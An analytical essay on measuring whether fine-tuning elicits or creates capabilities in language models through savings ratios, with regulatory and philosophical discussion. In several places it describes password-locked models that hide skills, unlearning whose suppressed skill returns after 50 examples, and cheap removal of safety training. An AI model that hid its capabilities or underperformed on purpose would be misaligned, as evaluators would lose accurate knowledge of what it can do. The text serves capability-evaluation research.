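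The search for good training settings should give both models the same number of attempts, not the same compute. Suppose one fine-tuning run takes an hour and one from-scratch run takes 100 hours. Trying 20 settings then takes 20 hours for fine-tuning and 2,000 hours for training from scratch. If the from-scratch model got only 20 hours, it couldn't finish a single run. With equal numbers of attempts, the ratio of from-scratch to fine-tuning time is 100 whether or not the evaluator counts the search. But counting it raises the fine-tuning total from 1 hour to 20, which matters when estimating how much compute an attacker would need.

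### Whether to count earlier pre-training

All the detector ratios so far leave out the training done on ImageNet. Someone who downloads a pre-trained network can ignore that training because somebody else has already done it, but someone deciding whether to pre-train a network in the first place has to count it.

He and colleagues compared the total amount of training under several definitions. They assumed that the pre-trained network made 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images and then 24 passes through COCO, while the network trained from scratch made 72 passes through COCO. The figures in the table use these assumptions and count each image once per pass.

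| What counts as training | Pre-trained | From random weights | From-scratch total divided by pre-trained total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images | 2.8 million | 8.5 million | 3 |
| All images | 131 million | 8.5 million | 0.07 |
| All pixels | 9.4 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 0.96 |

Depending on how the amount of training is defined, pre-training cuts it to a third, raises it about fifteenfold or makes almost no difference. Counting pixels gives a very different result from counting images because the COCO pictures are much larger than the ImageNet ones.

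When the question is whether a capability was latent, the evaluator should leave out pre-training for both models. Counting it for both would bring almost every ratio close to 1. Model A, for example, would have used $10^{12} + 10^8$ tokens, exactly as many as the from-scratch model. Counting it only for the comparison model is worse, because the filtered-data model in the example also needed $10^{12}$ tokens to learn English, and adding those to $C_{new}$ would raise A's ratio from 1 back to about $10^4$. Those tokens are needed to run the test, but they don't measure how hard the skill is to learn.

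### Runs that never reach the target

Sometimes the comparison model hasn't reached the target score when the budget runs out. If it has used $B$ by then, the evaluator knows only that

$$S > \frac{B}{C_{ft}}$$

On PASCAL VOC, the pre-trained detector reached 82.7 after 18,000 iterations, while the from-scratch one reached only 77.6 after 144,000. The ratio for a target of 82.7 is therefore above 8 (144,000/18,000). He and colleagues add that training longer didn't help. This matters because a model whose score is still rising may reach the target soon, but one that has leveled off probably won't without more data or a different method.

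If only the comparison model reaches the target, $S$ is below $C_{new}/B$, where $B$ is now the budget spent on fine-tuning the tested model. If neither model reaches it, there is no ratio to report.

Leaving out failed runs makes training from scratch look faster than it is. Suppose five from-scratch runs with different random seeds have a limit of 100,000 examples each. Three reach the target after 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 examples, and two don't reach it within the limit. The average of the successful runs is about 33,000. The median of all five is 50,000, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing how long the failed runs would have taken. If fine-tuning takes 100 examples, the ratio of from-scratch to fine-tuning examples is about 333 using the average and 500 using the median.

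Lowering the target until every run reaches it gives an exact ratio, but for an easier task. An evaluator who does this should also report the bound for the original target.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues used a different baseline when they surveyed ways to improve models after pre-training. They compared each method with simply scaling up the original training. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, has four steps:

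1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute $C$ and measure its score, $p$.
2. Apply the improvement, such as fine-tuning, to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score, $p^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that it would take to reach $p^*$ by original training alone.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

For example, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore above 20. Most of the figures are lower bounds like this one, because Davidson and colleagues took them from published results and ran no experiments of their own.

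The savings ratio is the gain divided by the fine-tuning compute, where the fine-tuning compute is expressed as a fraction of the original training compute. For this ratio, the comparison model is a larger model with more of the same pre-training and no fine-tuning.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Savings ratio against scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 | about 0.1% | above 20,000 |
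| WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a web browser | above 13 | about 0.01% | above 130,000 |
| InstructGPT, on following instructions | above 3,900 | about 0.31% | above 1.2 million |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and math text, on math tests | above 67 | about 10% | above 670 |

These enormous ratios don't show that the capabilities were latent. More pre-training is a very inefficient way to learn something that rarely appears in the pre-training data. In the extreme case, a developer invents a fact and fine-tunes a model on it. No amount of the original data would teach the model that fact, so $C'$ and the gain are both infinite, even though the model didn't know the fact before fine-tuning. Toolformer's gain also comes partly from its tools, such as a calculator, whose answers were never in the model's weights.

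The gain also varies with the test. InstructGPT's gain was above 3,900 for following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language benchmarks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" and problems with the measure among its main limitations.

Compute-equivalent gain is more useful to a developer choosing between fine-tuning an existing model and training a larger one. It can also help a regulator estimate how much a model might improve after release. Neither needs to know whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it.

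### The European Union's one-third guideline

Regulators also compare fine-tuning with the original training when assigning legal duties. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend these duties to a company that modifies somebody else's model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

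If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models) and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the rule doesn't apply to the original provider, whose further training always counts as part of the same model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

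The guideline uses the ratio

$$\frac{C_{ft}}{C_{pre}}$$

where $C_{pre}$ is the compute for the original training. The savings ratio, $C_{new}/C_{ft}$, has no such term, because it depends on how hard the particular skill is to learn. Models A and B show the difference. Fine-tuning took $10^8$ tokens for A and $10^4$ for B, or about 0.01% and 0.000001% of their pre-training. Both are far below a third, although A learned the whole skill from fine-tuning. A would have needed more than 3,000 times as much fine-tuning to cross the line.

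The Commission wants to identify modifications large enough to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so that the company responsible for the change also documents it. It isn't trying to find out what the original model could do. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications may be large enough at present.

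Compute is only a loose guide to how much a model has changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DeepSeek R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so an outside company that had done it would have stayed below the one-third threshold. Much smaller modifications can matter too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites researchers who cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its capabilities.

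In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring the change in behavior directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. But they see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. The password-locked models also show that a change in behavior doesn't settle whether the capability is new.

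Regulators also have to decide whether to count the compute from earlier training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer whose model is just below a regulatory compute threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old one instead, using less compute than the threshold. If regulators counted only the fine-tuning compute, they would miss a model whose total compute is over the limit. For models with systemic risk, the Commission prevents this by including the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on.

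Some of its accounting rules don't suit a savings report. For example, they leave out failed experiments that only teach the developers something, but a savings report should include failed attempts to find good training settings.

### What a savings report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a savings ratio:

- **The capability and the target score**, including which prerequisites count as part of the capability, and how the tested model scored before fine-tuning.
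- **The comparison models**, with their size, design, initialization and pre-training data. For a filtered-data model, this includes what the filter removed, what replaced it and how much target material probably slipped through.
- **The unit of cost**, such as examples, tokens, steps or compute, and whether repeated passes through the same data count again.
- **The limits on data and compute** for each model, and the rule for ending a run.
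- **The search for training settings**, with the number of settings tried for each model and the total cost of the search.
- **The full curves** of score against cost for both models, with the spread across random seeds, so that readers can calculate the ratio for other targets.
- **Every run that missed the target**, with its final score, the budget it had used and whether it was still improving. The ratio should then appear as a bound.
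- **Any earlier training left out of the costs**, with its size if known, so that readers who don't regard it as sunk can add it back.

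## Does a large saving show that the capability was already there?

An evaluator can report all of this correctly, get a savings ratio of 250, and still not know whether the model had the capability before fine-tuning. The answer depends on what a saving is, and there are three main views.

On the definition view, calling a capability latent just means that fine-tuning gives a large saving over training from scratch. The Codex paper comes close to this view when it counts a model as capable of whatever it can do after a little fine-tuning. Solubility works the same way. Calling sugar soluble means that it would dissolve in water, so a chemist who has watched it dissolve has no separate property left to find. The definition also fits what an attacker cares about, which is how many resources it takes to get the model to perform.

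On the evidence view, a saving is fallible evidence of something stored in the weights. The best support for this view comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual student, which relearned Korean much faster than a random student, even though the two made nearly identical predictions beforehand. Whatever explains the difference in speed was in the weights before relearning began, so it can't be the same thing as the speed itself.

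On the aptitude view, the ratio measures how well a model learns, and a model that learns well may not have the skill yet. Spanish speakers usually learn Italian faster than Japanese speakers do, but that doesn't mean they could already speak it. The clearest case comes from Maennel and colleagues, who found that some image networks learned new random labels faster after training on a different set of random labels.

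### Being able to learn and having learned

In *De Anima*, Aristotle distinguishes two senses in which a person can be a potential knower. Every human is one in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has studied grammar but is thinking about something else is one in the second sense, because they can use the knowledge at will unless something outside prevents it. Aristotle compares the two senses to saying that a boy may become a general and saying the same of a grown man.

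Learning something new takes instruction, but starting to use knowledge one already has is a different kind of change. Aristotle thought it "ought not to be called teaching but something else", and AI researchers now call it elicitation.

A password-locked model fits Aristotle's description of the grammarian well. The lock prevents the model from using its skill, and the password removes that obstacle without changing any weights. Fine-tuning fits less well, because it changes the weights whether it elicits a skill or teaches one. Ebbinghaus also differs from the grammarian, because he had to study a forgotten list again before he could recite it.

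Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of potential by the learner's present state, not by how long the next step takes. A gifted beginner might learn a rule of grammar in an hour, while a grammarian recovering from an illness might need a week to use it again. If we went by time alone, the beginner would seem to be the one who already knew the rule. If Aristotle is right, a savings ratio can be evidence of which kind of potential a model has, but the kind doesn't depend on the ratio.

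### Locke's objection

Two thousand years later, philosophers argued about whether people are born with certain ideas and principles, such as "Whatever is, is". Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, objected that young children show no sign of knowing such things. A defender could answer that the principles are in the child's mind but the child isn't aware of them yet. Locke replied that this could only mean that the child can learn them, in which case every truth that people ever learn would be innate, and "innate" would mean no more than "learnable". The trivialization objection makes the same argument about "latent".

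Locke's opponents also had something like a savings test. They argued that people accept these principles as soon as they hear them and understand the words, so the principles must have been there already. Locke had three replies:

- **Too many truths pass.** People agree just as quickly that one and two are equal to three, that white is not black and that a square is not a circle. Quick agreement would therefore give the mind "legions of innate propositions".
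- **Earlier learning explains the speed.** A child who has learned what apples and fire are will agree at once that an apple is not fire. The same child may need years to accept the general principle that nothing can both be and not be, because its terms are harder to learn.
- **The principles need proposing at all.** If they were already in the mind, nobody should have to hear them first.

Locke's point about earlier learning is the prerequisite problem, in which a model learns a skill quickly because it already knows something the skill requires, such as English. His last point is weaker, because memories also need prompting and we don't conclude from this that they weren't there.

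### Leibniz's marble

Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding* with an argument based on memory. People know countless things they aren't thinking about and can't always recall when they need to. If the mind can store what it has learned without being aware of it, it might also store something it never learned. Having something without using it is therefore different from being able to acquire it.

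Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules from a plain block, but it is equally suited to any other figure. If the veins in a block already outline Hercules, then Hercules is in a way innate in it, though the sculptor must still work hard to expose and polish the veins. Leibniz wrote that people have "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" rather than a "naked faculty" of understanding. He held that the mind's special relation to certain truths makes them easy and natural to grasp, which is why people call them innate.

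Leibniz didn't treat ease as the test of innateness, so this isn't an argument for the definition view, though it sounds like one. He accepted that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, including theorems that take great effort to find, and he denied that learning something shows it wasn't innate. His test was whether the mind could find the truth within itself. In one of his examples, a dialogue by Plato, Socrates uses what a modern evaluator would call prompting, leading a child to difficult truths just by asking questions.

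An older comparison, from Descartes, fits the aptitude view better. Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1* quotes a passage in which Descartes calls ideas innate in the sense that gout is innate in some families. Babies in these families don't have gout, but they are born with a tendency to develop it. A high savings ratio could likewise show that a model is disposed to acquire a skill it doesn't have.

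The savings test measures whether the pre-trained model learns one task faster than the comparison model does. But the veined block of marble is special because it favors Hercules over other figures, so the evaluator should also measure the savings for other tasks of similar difficulty that the model has never learned. If the savings ratio is about 250 for all of them, the model is just a good learner in general. If it is 250 for one task and 10 for the rest, something in the model favors that task. Nelson's shuffled word pairs served as the same kind of check in experiments on people.

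### A better training method

A savings ratio can fall without any change in the tested model. Suppose fine-tuning takes 400 examples and training from scratch takes 100,000, so the ratio is 250. If a researcher then finds a better way to initialize new networks, and training from scratch takes only 20,000 examples, the ratio falls to 50. With a threshold of 100, the same model would no longer count as having the latent capability. In experiments by Stern's group, better initial embeddings similarly removed the whole advantage of training on cellular automata first.

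A defender of the definition view could accept this result, since a person can stop being the tallest in a class without shrinking if someone taller joins. The change matters to an attacker, because the model now offers less of an advantage over starting from nothing. But an evaluator may be asking what the model had learned, and the new initialization method doesn't change that.

A better reply is to define the ratio by the most efficient possible training method rather than the best one known. On that definition, the new method corrected an estimate of the ratio, which itself never changed. The definition needs some limit on what counts as a method, because the most efficient way to produce a skilled network is to write down the finished weights, which takes no training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure has such a limit because it uses the length of the program, and a program that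 writes out billions of weights would be very long. However, nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, so this version of the definition view defines latency by a quantity that researchers can only estimate.

The evidence view avoids this problem. If a fresh model turns out to learn quickly too, the saving measured earlier came partly from a poor baseline, and the evaluator should be less confident that the tested model had stored anything.

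### Skills that are cheap to learn

Some skills are so easy that no model could show a large saving on them. Even a model that has a skill needs some examples to show it which task the user wants. Call this number $s$. Suppose a fresh model needs $k$ more examples to learn the skill itself, and the tested model needs $r$ more to recover it. Then

$$S = \frac{s+k}{s+r} \le 1 + \frac{k}{s}$$

If $s$ is 10 and $k$ is 40, the ratio can't exceed 5, even if the tested model has the skill perfectly and $r$ is zero. With the same $s$, the ratio can reach a threshold of 100 only if a fresh model needs at least 990 examples beyond the first 10 to learn the skill.

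For example, a developer could teach a model to tell whether a string of digits starts with a 1, then lock the skill behind a password. The model would get every answer right with the password, so it would clearly have the skill, but it would fail the savings test.

The best reply is that the verdict hardly matters for such skills, because anyone who wants a model to have one can teach it with 50 examples. An evaluator therefore loses little by reporting that the test is inconclusive. This is a good defense of the test as a practical tool, but the definition view still fails, because the locked model has a hidden skill without a large saving. Subtracting $s$ from both example counts would remove the limit, but the result would depend heavily on a small number that is hard to estimate.

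### Where to draw the line

If the threshold is 100, a capability counts as latent at a ratio of 101 but not at 99. The two models could be almost identical, and measurement error alone could move either one across the threshold.

Evaluators don't need an arbitrary threshold for latency if they treat it as a matter of degree. Since ratios multiply, the logarithm is a convenient scale, on which ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3. A ratio of 250 is about 2.4. If this consists of factors of 2.5 for initialization, 20 for general pre-training and 5 for training on the task's own content, their logarithms are 0.4, 1.3 and 0.7. Only 0.7 of the 2.4 is then evidence of the particular capability. A graded score still needs the right comparison model.

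A developer who has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model, needs a threshold for the ratio. On the evidence view, experiments can help choose it. Suppose researchers test 100 models with hidden skills and 100 that never learned them, and 80 of the first group and 10 of the second have a ratio above 100. A ratio above 100 then multiplies the odds that a model has the skill by 8. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to about 89%.

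The right threshold would then depend on which mistake is worse. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about how reliably a model must succeed to count as capable. For something like hate speech, it may be worrying if the model produces it in even one situation. The main weakness of this approach is that skills researchers plant and hide may behave differently from skills that models learn in ordinary pre-training.

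### Was Python latent in an English-only model?

In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, a model pre-trained on English text could learn as much from a Python dataset as a model trained from scratch would from one several hundred times larger. If a capability counts as latent whenever fine-tuning needs at least 100 times less data than training from scratch, then Python was latent in a model that had read almost no code.

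A defender could argue that some of the capability was already there. Python uses English words such as "if", "not" and "return", and programmers write comments and name variables in English, so a model trained on English can predict parts of a program without having learned Python. But predicting parts of a program falls far short of writing one that works, and the experiment measured only prediction.

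Changing the comparison is more promising. Instead of using training from scratch as the baseline, the evaluator can use a model whose pre-training data left Python out. The English-only model is already a model of this kind, apart from stray code on web pages, so the ratio is 1 and no longer suggests that the model could already write Python. The several-hundredfold saving was real, but it came from knowing English and from whatever general abilities a model gets by learning to predict text.

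Nobody has measured whether the same English models save as much on very different material. The closest evidence comes from human languages. De Souza and colleagues found that pre-training saved almost the same amount of Arabic data whether it was in English, Russian or Chinese. This looks more like a general aptitude than a capability specific to Arabic that was already there.

### Trying and succeeding

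Some accounts of capability don't require a comparison with a model trained from scratch. Harding and Sharadin start from the traditional philosophical idea that people are able to do what they would succeed at if they tried. To apply this to language models without assuming that the models have intentions, they count a model as trying to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output.

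One way to check this is to change the input. If a model is really adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded. A model told to answer 57 to everything would also get the original sum right, but it would fail the check because it would still answer 57 to the new one.

A model then has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds when it tries. To test this, an evaluator tries a range of conditions, discards the answers where the model wasn't trying, and measures how often the rest are right.

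This account gives the correct answer for a password-locked model, because the password is one of the conditions. It also points to a weakness in the savings test. Harding and Sharadin describe research on BERT, an early language model, which did well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. A pre-trained model might learn such a shortcut in a few steps and reach the target score with a large saving, without having the skill the test was meant to measure.

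The account has more trouble with skills that no known prompt brings out. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, so it can't be one of the conditions, and for these skills they fall back on the evidence view. If an evaluator has tried a thousand prompts without success, the bilingual student's Korean could be absent or could need a prompt the evaluator hasn't tried. Harding and Sharadin also allow evidence from a model's internal states, which might help.

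They also discuss a model trained so effectively that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to call it able to produce hate speech. They suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, which depends on how likely the model is to produce that action.

### What a model can produce within a budget

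In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) center their account on this kind of availability. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets. They call training elicitation if it only makes behaviors in this set more likely, and creation if it adds new behaviors to the set.

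The budget is essential. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write any program or proof. Without a budget, every model would be capable of everything, which is the trivialization objection again. If a correct answer has probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one in $N$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

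If one sample has a 0.1% chance of success ($p = 0.001$), 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Li and Liu would say such an answer lies in the tail of the model's distribution.

They show how training can turn a rare answer into a common one. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution $p_0$, the ideal result is

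$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Suppose a right answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one with 0.5, and the right answer earns 1 more point of reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the right answer becomes about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. The model's score could rise greatly even though training only reweighted answers it could already give.

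Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure accessible support. It depends on the sampling method and the budget, so it has its own threshold problem. It can also count lucky guesses. A model that picks one of four answers at random has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliable success excludes such guesses.

### A case where the two tests disagree

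Suppose a developer trains a model to translate English into Korean, then uses unlearning to suppress the skill. For a typical test sentence, the probability of an acceptable translation falls to $10^{-12}$. An evaluator who samples 10,000 translations of that sentence has about one chance in 100 million of seeing an acceptable one. With that many samples, Korean translation is outside the model's accessible support, and any training that restores it counts as creating a capability.

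The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on 50 sentence pairs, and it translates well again. A filtered-data model, with the same design and equally good training settings, needs 50,000 pairs. The savings ratio is 1,000, so by the savings test the capability was latent.

Both measurements can be correct, because sampling shows what the model produces with its current weights, while the savings ratio shows how much those weights help with further training. An evaluator who relied on sampling alone would miss a skill that an attacker could restore with 50 examples.

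Li and Liu have a possible answer, because their budgets cover optimization as well as sampling. If 50 training examples fit within the budget, Korean translation was accessible after all. But then they need a reason for the budget to include 50 examples but not 50,000. The most natural reason is that a model that never learned Korean needs 50,000, which again relies on a comparison model.

Another approach is to compare what goes into the model with what comes out. In *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, Khalidi argues that a capacity is innate if it tends to appear after input that is poor compared with the capacity itself. Khalidi notes in another paper that sufficiently explicit prompting might as well count as teaching.

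Applied to fine-tuning, his idea suggests that a capability was already there when a model learns more than its examples contain. When a few algebra solutions restore a locked model's ability to do geometry, that ability must have come from somewhere else. Learning random labels doesn't pass this test, because the model has to see every label it learns. The idea doesn't fully separate stored skills from aptitude, though, since a good learner can also learn a lot from a few examples.

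### Does the test answer the trivialization objection?

The comparison model determines whether the savings test answers the objection. The table shows the expected ratios for a skill that requires fluent English.

| Comparison model | Random network | Fluent model that never learned the skill | Fluent model that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeat of pre-training | High if the skill costs much less than pre-training | High | Higher |
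| From-scratch model | About 1 | High | Higher |
| Narrowly filtered-data model | Below 1 | About 1 | High |

If the evaluator compares fine-tuning with a full repeat of pre-training, even a random network can pass, so a large saving does not show that the capability was already there. Comparing fine-tuning with training a model from scratch on the skill itself excludes random networks, but a fluent model that never learned the skill can still pass. In that case, the ratio measures the model's aptitude for learning the skill, and "latent" would apply to nearly every language-dependent skill in modern language models, much as "innate" applied to too many truths in Locke's argument.

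Only the comparison with a good filtered-data model answers the objection, because those two models can be equally able to learn. When they are, a large saving shows that the tested model kept something from its earlier training on the skill, though perhaps not the whole skill. A small saving doesn't show that the model had kept nothing, because a model can relearn a skill slowly even when it still has part of it stored.

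The capabilities a trained model can acquire differ in origin. Researchers can test this by leaving the relevant material out of one model's training, keeping it in another's, and measuring how much sooner the second one learns. Locke wrote that if a truth could be in the mind unperceived, he could see no such difference among the truths a mind is capable of knowing.
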